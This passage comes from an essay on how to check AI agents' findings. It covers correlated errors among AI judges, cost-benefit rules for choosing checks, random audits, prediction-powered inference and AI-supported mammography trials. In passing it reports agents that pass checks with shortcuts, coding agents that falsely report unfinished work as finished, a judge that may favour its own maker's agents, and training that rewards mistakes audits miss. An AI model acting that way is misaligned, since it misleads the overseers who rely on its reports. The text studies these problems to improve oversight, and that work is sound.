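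These rates are all far below the 70 percent in the earlier example. If reviewers each caught 40 percent of errors, a finding approved by three of them would have about a 5 percent chance of being false, even with independent misses.

### Two judges of the same thirty papers

Nine AI agents wrote papers on unsolved research problems, and GPT-6 Astra judged which papers passed an integrity audit. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers using the same instructions, criteria and grading code. Both judges found that papers by OpenAI's agents failed the fewest criteria, followed by those from Anthropic's agents and then those from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

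Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers and Astra passed 6. They gave the same verdict on 22, only about five more than the 17 expected if each had picked its papers at random.

Running either judge again would not have revealed the disagreement. Astra gave the same result on 93 to 99 percent of the criteria when it repeated a review, and Opus 5.5 did so on 98 to 100 percent. A judge can be consistent and still be too strict or too lenient. No human expert settled the disputed criteria, so nobody knows which judge was closer to the truth.

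Opus 5.5 may also have favoured its own company's agents. The rate at which it failed Anthropic's agents was 8.6 percentage points lower than Astra's, compared with 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's agents and 3.8 points lower for the open-weight ones. These differences could be due to chance. Astra also failed OpenAI's agents on only 3.5 percent of criteria, which left Opus 5.5 little room to be more lenient with them.

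The shared ranking is more convincing than the pass rates. Astra is an OpenAI model, so its high marks for OpenAI's agents could be favouritism, but that wouldn't explain why Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, also ranked OpenAI's agents above Anthropic's. Both judges could still share some other bias, such as a preference for tidy files.

### Which differences make agreement informative

A second system often helps most when it uses different data. Suppose somebody changed the network settings on the night of the outage and the log doesn't record the change. Two systems that read only the log could both wrongly blame the release, however different their training. A system that also read the network records could discover the mistake.

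Checking with a different method can help even when the data are the same. In a test on 129 numbers, 35 of which lacked the right source, Alfaqeeh and colleagues' rule-based checker and Opus 5.5 each accepted some of the 35, but only one was accepted by both. Independent errors would have produced about two such cases. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were supported. The sample is small, and the two weren't fully separate because the checker had selected the file entries that Opus 5.5 saw. Still, the contrast is large with Hossain and colleagues' three leading models, which made the same error together 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent.

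Eigner and colleagues recommend using tools with different *grounds of trust*, or reasons to believe their results. A formal proof and a numerical calculation, for example, have different grounds. Rounding could cause the same error in two numerical programs, but it wouldn't affect a formal proof. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that they assume such tools fail in different cases. They also want each tool to start from the author's original wording of a theorem, because two tools that share a misreading of it will agree about the wrong statement.

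They would keep the first system's reasoning from an auditor as well. This stops the auditor from copying a mistake, though Song's results suggest it doesn't prevent mistakes the same model would make anyway. The fresh Claude sessions found largely the same errors as the sessions that remembered writing the work.

Adding another copy of a model to a panel may help very little. Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the random choices in training. Adding the second was worth about a tenth of an independent vote. Choosing models from different companies also helped less than one might expect. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

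The effect of adding a second prompt is harder to judge. Hossain and colleagues asked five smaller models to choose between responses, then to do so again after scoring each response. The extra five judgements raised the effective number of votes from 2.8 to 3.75, but the majority's accuracy fell from 70.5 to 60.3 percent, partly because ten votes can tie and ties counted as errors. Independence is not enough without accuracy, since a reviewer who guessed at random would share no blind spots with the others but would add no useful information.

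Tieman and Markou looked for a better way to predict shared mistakes than by who made the models. They used a file-compression program to measure how many patterns two models' writing shared, after allowing for how often each character appeared. Models whose writing had less in common tended to share fewer mistakes on unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship is weak, so the measure might help someone choose between two possible reviewers but can't show that either is independent.

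### What an AI reviewer can add

So far the reviewers have mostly read and judged work. The best argument for using an AI reviewer is that it can also run computations. Human referees rarely rerun a paper's computations, because this can take days and they have other work.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) describes a hypothetical paper that claims a 0.5 percent improvement in image recognition. An AI system that imitates a referee might praise the idea and complain about missing citations. The article proposes that the system instead repeat the training with several random seeds to see whether the improvement survives. The system could also check that no test images had leaked into the training data and that the researchers had set up the competing method properly.

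They argue for this approach but don't measure its results, though the reasoning seems sound. A rerun leaves output that another person can open, so the referee doesn't have to rely on the reviewing system's account. It may also catch errors that reading can't reveal. In the earlier example, adding reviewers who only read can't bring the chance of error below 4.76 percent. If reruns caught half of the invisible errors, that limit would fall to about 2.4 percent.

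Running the same code again can expose an invented result, but a bug in the code will produce the same wrong number. Finding the bug may require writing a new program from the paper's description, and even then both programs could be based on the same misunderstanding.

### When an approval can replace a human check

A second system's approval can replace a human check if that system rarely approves the first system's false findings of the same kind. Its general accuracy doesn't show how often it makes this mistake. To measure that, someone has to collect past findings that people have shown to be false, give them to the second system without revealing the answers, and count how many it approves. Planted errors are a weaker test, since they may not resemble the mistakes that both systems naturally make.

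Suppose 20 percent of the first agent's findings are false, and the second system approves 5 percent of the false findings and all of the true ones. An approved finding then has about a 1.2 percent chance of being false. A human reviewer might do no better, particularly after reading the agent's explanation. People also share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

Few groups have measured how reliable agreement between research agents is. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result their agents produced, and found no major scientific error in the part they checked themselves. They still consider the error rate of such reviews an open question.

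In the outage example, the test is practical for (a), because colleagues can easily collect miscounts from old logs and see whether a second system notices them. It is harder for (c), because a company has few past outages whose causes anyone knows for certain. For (e), that no customer data were affected, a second agent that searches the same files for the same names will probably also find nothing, so the engineer would learn more from the dummy-account test.

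## How to divide limited checking time

Setting up the dummy-account test might take the engineer an hour, during which she couldn't look into anything else. To choose between checks, she has to compare what each might save with what it takes to run, using the same unit for both. For an outage, she can use minutes of work.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a finding is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* the loss that the reviewer avoids by learning of it in time, and *t* the cost of the check. A reviewer who accepts the finding unchecked loses *pL* on average. One who checks first pays *t* and still suffers the loss when the finding is wrong and the check misses it, so the average cost is *t* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is therefore the cheaper course when

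*p* × *d* × *L* > *t*.

If there isn't time for every check that passes this test, the reviewer can rank findings by *pdL*/*t*, the expected saving per minute of checking.

You et al. divide the cost of a check by how decisive its evidence is, and call the result the effective cost. An hour-long check with a 50% chance of exposing a mistake has an effective cost of two hours. A simulation that leaves out the mechanism that matters can have a high effective cost even if it is quick to run.

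A check can also do harm by rejecting a true finding. If it rejects true findings with probability *f*, and each false alarm wastes *F* minutes, the reviewer should subtract (1 − *p*)*fF* from the expected saving. For example, if a finding has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and a check catches 90 percent of mistakes, saving 500 minutes per catch, the average saving is 4.5 minutes. If the check also rejects 5 percent of true findings and each rejection wastes 100 minutes, false alarms waste 4.95 minutes on average, so the check isn't worth running even if it takes no time.

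A check can avoid a loss only if its result can still change what happens. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes reviews that can stop an action from advisory reviews, which may record a rejection while the action goes ahead. If the company's software will automatically undo the release at 03:00, a check on (d) that finishes at 03:10 avoids no loss.

### Eighty minutes for five findings

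Suppose the engineer has 80 minutes and puts these invented values on the five findings.

| Finding | Chance it is wrong | Chance the check reveals it | Loss avoided (minutes) | Cost (minutes) | Expected saving (minutes) | Saving per minute spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b) A release finished at 01:58 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 300 | 1 | 8.55 | 8.55 |
| (a) The log shows 412 timeouts | 0.03 | 0.95 | 300 | 2 | 8.55 | 4.28 |
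| (d) Undoing the release will stop them | 0.2 | 0.8 | 400 | 15 | 64 | 4.27 |
| (e) No customer data were affected | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 60 | 250 | 4.17 |
| (c) The release caused the timeouts | 0.25 | 0.7 | 600 | 40 | 105 | 2.63 |

She reruns the count for (a) and checks the release history and the current time for (b). She tests (d) by undoing the release on one server and watching it, and (e) by planting dummy accounts and repeating the search. Checking (c) would take 40 minutes because she would have to re-derive it in full from the log and the release history. The loss if (e) is wrong is about two working weeks, because a company that has wrongly told customers their data are safe has a lot to correct.

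Every check is worth the time it takes, but all five would take 118 minutes. She works down the list and checks (b), (a), (d) and (e), which takes 78 minutes. An hour of that goes to checking the claim that something is absent. The two findings she can look up take three minutes together, so she has little reason to skip them, even though both are probably right.

Finding (c) is the most likely to be wrong, but she doesn't re-derive it because the check on (d) tests one of its consequences in 15 minutes. A restart alone might stop the timeouts, so she could also restart a second server without undoing the release and compare the two. She needn't follow the order of the table. While the service is still failing, she would do the three short checks first and leave (e) until just before somebody writes to customers.

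Changing one value can reorder the list. If the engineer could only repeat the agent's search for (e), she would probably miss whatever the agent had missed. With a detection chance of 0.1 instead of 0.5, that check would take 60 minutes and save only 50 on average, so she should drop it and spend the time on (c).

The agent can also change the order. If its report had listed the servers without the release, she could test (c) in 2 minutes instead of 40. Even if this test revealed a mistake only 60 percent of the time, it would save 45 minutes for each minute spent and move to the top. All five checks would then fit exactly into 80 minutes.

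Ranking can fail when one check would take most of the available time. With only 60 minutes, an engineer who went down the original list and skipped what didn't fit would check (b), (a), (d) and (c), for an expected saving of 186 minutes. Checking only (e) would save an expected 250 minutes. If there are only a handful of findings, she can compare the possible combinations of checks.

The table also treats the findings as separate, though (c) rests partly on the time given in (b). A finding that supports others should carry part of their losses:

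*L*ᵢ + Σ *r*ᵢⱼ*L*ⱼ,

where *r*ᵢⱼ is how much the chance that finding *j* is wrong rises when finding *i* is wrong. If a false (b) would raise the chance that (c) is wrong from 25 to 85 percent, (b) carries another 0.6 × 600 = 360 minutes, and checking it saves about 19 minutes instead of 9. The sum needs some care, since the time wasted on undoing a harmless release belongs to both (c) and (d) and should count only once. It does explain why a finding becomes more worth checking as people build on it, even if nobody has any new reason to doubt it.

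### What a check can miss

The detection chance is probably the easiest of the four values to get wrong. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead it used the one fly with the most data to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the results fell within the laboratory's tolerance and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked.

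Comparing the output with the expected values was likely to reveal a wrong number but very unlikely to reveal this mistake, which could produce a badly wrong number on the next batch of flies. A single value of *d* hides that difference. When a finding could be wrong in several ways, a reviewer can estimate *pdL* for each kind of mistake and add the results.

A researcher in the same laboratory had a much quicker check for another task, in which the agent had to label when each of a fly's legs was on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls, and anyone can check this in seconds. But the plot still looks right if the agent has shifted every label by one video frame, which can happen when data pass between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one.

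Reading everything the agents did might expose such mistakes, but it would take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour just to read them.

### If the error chances are guesses

One objection is that the engineer made up the 25 percent chance that (c) is wrong, and multiplying it by other made-up numbers doesn't make it more reliable.

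The engineer often doesn't need to know the exact chance of an error. A check is worth the time it takes when *p* is above *t*/(*dL*), which is 0.7 percent for (a), 0.35 percent for (b), 9.5 percent for (c), 4.7 percent for (d) and 2.4 percent for (e). Opening the log is worthwhile if she thinks the agent gets more than about one count in 140 wrong. By the rule of three, she could skip it with much confidence only after colleagues had done about 430 checks in a row without finding an error.

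The choice of checks also stays the same if the guesses are fairly far off. In her 80 minutes, the engineer can do (a), (b) and (d), and then either (c) or (e). She does better with (e) as long as its chance of being wrong is above 4.2 percent. Either guess alone, the 10 percent or the 5,000 minutes, could therefore be more than twice too high without changing the plan. If both were twice too high, though, (e) would save only 62.5 minutes on average and she should choose (c).

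The objection is strongest when the rule multiplies several guessed values, none of them measured. Rare disasters are the worst case. If a loss of a million minutes has a chance of between one in a thousand and one in a million, the expected loss is between 1,000 minutes and one minute, so you can't use the rule to decide whether an hour's check is worthwhile. Writing the values down is still of some use, because a colleague who disagrees can say which number is wrong. It is better to measure how often each kind of finding fails, but following the allocation rule strictly makes that harder.

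### Why some checks should be random

An engineer who applied the table every night would never re-derive a cause, so her 25 percent would always be a guess, and she might not notice if the agent got worse at finding causes. She could avoid this by picking one outage in ten at random and re-deriving its cause the next day, when the service is running again and she has more time to spare.

Random samples are inefficient when serious mistakes are rare. In Jarmak's example, 1,000 items include 20 defects. A random sample of 100 will contain about two, so missing one would lower a reviewer's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Reviewers can pick more of the kinds of items that tend to contain defects, as long as they weight the results to match the real mix of items.

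Random checks matter more when a developer uses the results of checks to reward an AI system in training. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. If the checks always cover the same things, the system can earn full reward by getting those right and being careless about the rest, whether or not it has anything like an intention to cheat.

Random audits can discourage false claims that the same amount of checking would miss if it always covered the same kinds of claim. Suppose that in training a false claim of success earns 1 point if nobody catches it and loses 4 if somebody does, while an honest admission of failure earns nothing. If people audit a random share *q* of the claims and catch each audited false claim with probability *d*, a false claim earns 1 − 5*qd* points on average. With *d* at 0.8, honesty scores better on average when people audit more than a quarter of the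 claims. But if they always audit the same quarter, such as claims about tests, false claims of other kinds earn the full point every time.

You and colleagues built a model of the same pressure on human authors. A journal can check only as many claims as its reviewers have hours for. If 1,000 claims each need two hours and the reviewers have 500 hours, it can check a quarter, and it judges the others by appearance. An author puts a share *h* of their effort into being right and the rest into looking right, and receives

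*f*(*h*) + (1 − *q*)*γ*(1 − *h*),

where *f* is the return on sound work, *q* is the chance of a check, and *γ* measures how well polish pays when nobody checks. Taking *f*(*h*) = *h* − *h*²/2 and *γ* = 1.2 as an illustration, the author does best with *h* = 1 − 1.2(1 − *q*). That is 40 percent honest effort when the journal checks half of its claims, 10 percent when it checks a quarter, and none when it checks a sixth or fewer. The model has no data behind it, and real authors care about more than acceptance. Its useful point is that a journal's good reputation reflects how much it used to check, so honest effort can collapse before the reputation does.

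If a system loses reward during training whenever an audit catches a mistake, it may learn to make mistakes that audits miss, and *d* will fall without anybody noticing. Developers can guard against this by keeping some audits out of training and using them only for measurement.

### Accepting labels by the thousand

A random sample can also make a large set of AI findings usable without anyone checking most of them. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts of its agents' work and wants to know how many contain a false claim of success. An AI system reads them all and labels 12 percent as positive, meaning they contain one. People then read a random 400 and overturn 14 of the AI's positive labels and 2 of its negative ones.

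In the sample, the AI counted 12 more positives than people did, or 3 percent of 400. Subtracting that from the AI's total gives

12% + (2 − 14)/400 = 12% − 3% = 9%.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general form of this correction in 2023 and called it *prediction-powered inference*. The margin of error comes mostly from the sample. The difference between the human label and the AI's is −1 for 14 transcripts, +1 for 2 and 0 for the other 384. The standard deviation of these differences is about 0.2, and dividing it by the square root of 400 gives a standard error of 1 percentage point. The 95 percent interval is therefore 9 percent plus or minus about 2 points.

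If the company had used only the 400 human labels, the margin would have been about 2.8 points. It would have needed roughly twice as many human labels to match the margin it got by also using the AI's labels. The gain depends on the AI agreeing with people most of the time. If people overturned one label in five, the plain correction would be less precise than the human sample alone, though later versions of the method avoid this by giving poor labels less weight.

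The 9 percent figure is trustworthy despite the errors in individual labels. If the sample is typical, about 350 of the AI's 1,200 positive labels are wrong, and it has missed about 50 real cases. A manager could use the overall rate to decide whether the agents need retraining, but any single label may be wrong, so the manager should read the transcript before telling a customer that an agent misled them.

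The method needs a random sample and human labels that people are willing to treat as correct. It also covers only the transcripts that the company sampled from. The outside reviews of Anthropic's candidate flaws can't correct the total this way because the selection wasn't random.

### What auditors must redo

Accountants have rules for a similar problem. When external auditors examine a company's accounts, its internal auditors, who are usually employees, have often already tested some of the same things. ISA 610, the international standard on using that work, revised in 2013, requires external auditors to first judge whether the internal auditors are competent, whether their position in the company allows them to be objective, and whether they work systematically, with quality control. If any of these is missing, the external auditors may not use the work.

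Even when all three are present, external auditors must do more of the work themselves where it calls for more judgement or the risk of a serious misstatement is higher. They must also reperform some of the internal auditors' work that they use. They can repeat a test on the same items or, if that isn't possible, on similar ones. The standard requires reperformance somewhere in the body of work as a whole, not in every area, and leaves the amount to the external auditors' judgement. They keep sole responsibility for their opinion on the accounts.

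Much of this carries over to an agent's report. Naming a cause takes far more judgement than counting timeouts, so the engineer should do more of the diagnosis herself. The objectivity condition would rule out relying on an agent's claim that its own repair had worked. Reperformance means redoing part of the work to find out whether the rest can be relied on. An engineer does the same when she re-derives one cause in ten to check whether she can accept the other nine.

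### One radiologist or two

A large Swedish trial used AI to divide radiologists' time. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about 2,300 second readings.

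The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned them to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, an AI system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10.

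In earlier studies of the same version, 87 to 90 percent of the cancers that screening detects were in examinations scoring 10. If the cancers that only a second reader catches were distributed the same way, a second reading would find about one in every 260 examinations scoring 10 and one in every 17,000 others. They are probably more spread out, because they are harder to see. Only 45 percent of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years, were in examinations scoring 10. At that percentage, a second reading would find about one cancer in every 500 examinations scoring 10 and one in every 3,700 others, so it would still be far more useful for those scoring 10.

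Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that 7.2 percent of examinations in the AI group scored 10. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in that group, 44 percent fewer than the 109,692 in the group without AI. They found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. They recalled almost the same number of women who turned out not to have cancer, 772 with AI support and 765 without.

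Those figures don't show how many cancers the radiologists missed. The trial's main test was therefore the rate of interval cancers, and its designers had decided in advance to accept at most 20 percent more of them in exchange for the saved work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole confidence interval lies below 1.2, so AI-supported reading met the limit, but it includes 1, so the trial didn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without, and it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups.

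This is strong evidence that a reading programme can move half of its checking effort without harm, but two features of the trial limit what we can conclude about triage. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more, and the trial can't show how many of the extra cancers radiologists found because of those marks. A radiologist also read every examination, including those with the lowest scores, so the trial supports replacing two checks with one, but not accepting a low score without any check.

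The scores also depend on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older and a newer version of a mammography model on past examinations. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figures were nearly the same, at 45.0 and 44.5 percent. A hospital that updates its software would need to measure again at which scores an examination needs a second reader.

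### Readers who follow the machine

A human check loses much of its value if the person goes along with the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence from medicine. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being given suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

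A wrong suggestion cut an inexperienced reader's detection chance from about 0.8 to 0.2. Under the allocation rule, a drop that large means the engineer's check on (d) would save 16 minutes on average and take 15, so it would hardly be worth making. The real effect is probably smaller, because the experiment used a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use have, and no patient depended on the answers.

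Readers can also rely too much on the absence of a warning from an AI. In a second experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. A reviewer who checks an agent's report only where the agent has raised a concern may likewise miss problems it didn't flag. Training does not guarantee that people will catch an AI's errors. In one trial, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, though the trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it.

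Human advice can cause the same problems. Physicians in another experiment did about equally badly when told that the same wrong advice came from a human expert. The MASAI radiologists didn't simply defer to the AI. Their instructions were to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9 percent of these women. They also read each examination before turning on the AI's marks, although they could see its score from the start.

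Sánchez finds that explanations an AI produces after the fact can raise readers' trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Making the output easier to check may matter more. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram in seconds by looking at that spot, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes a physician much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. That could be why access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores on difficult written cases, 76 percent with it and 74 percent without, when the model alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis because the trial didn't test it.

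An earlier experiment did test the idea on a simpler task. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to verify. They made less difference when checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze. Mazes are very different from outages, but the result fits the arithmetic for (c). The engineer would have 40 minutes of work left if given a page of reasoning about why the release was to blame, compared with two minutes if given a list of unaffected servers.

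### Tiers of review

Few reviewers will work out *pdL*/*t* for every line they read. Mo (2026), in *Position*, proposes a simpler scheme for AI-assisted science, with three levels of review. Programs check everything for consistency, format and basic statistics. People inspect a random sample and anything the programs flag. High-stakes claims get a full human review. Agents would get lighter supervision in fields where they have a long record of verified work, and more in new fields.

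The scheme agrees with the rule in most places. Automatic checks take so little effort that they are worth running even on findings that are almost certainly right, and the random sample supplies error rates that a reviewer would otherwise have to guess. The scheme goes wrong if people sort findings by stakes alone. Finding (e) has by far the highest stakes in the outage report, but a full review that only repeats the agent's search isn't worth an hour. The reviewer has to consider what a review could reveal before starting it.

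One of Mo's proposed triggers for human review is a drop in the agent's confidence. This would take little effort, and it might work if the company had measured how often the agent is wrong at each level of confidence. Without that measurement, the system under review decides what gets checked. The coding agents that reported unfinished work as finished probably would not have asked for help.

Passi and Singh raise a broader worry about any scheme whose top tier is a person. They argue that companies often name a human reviewer without giving that person the time, knowledge or authority to find and stop mistakes, so the reviewer is blamed for failures they couldn't have prevented. In the worked budget, an engineer with 10 minutes can check only (a) and (b). If the company also holds her responsible for (e), she has seven minutes left for a check that takes an hour.
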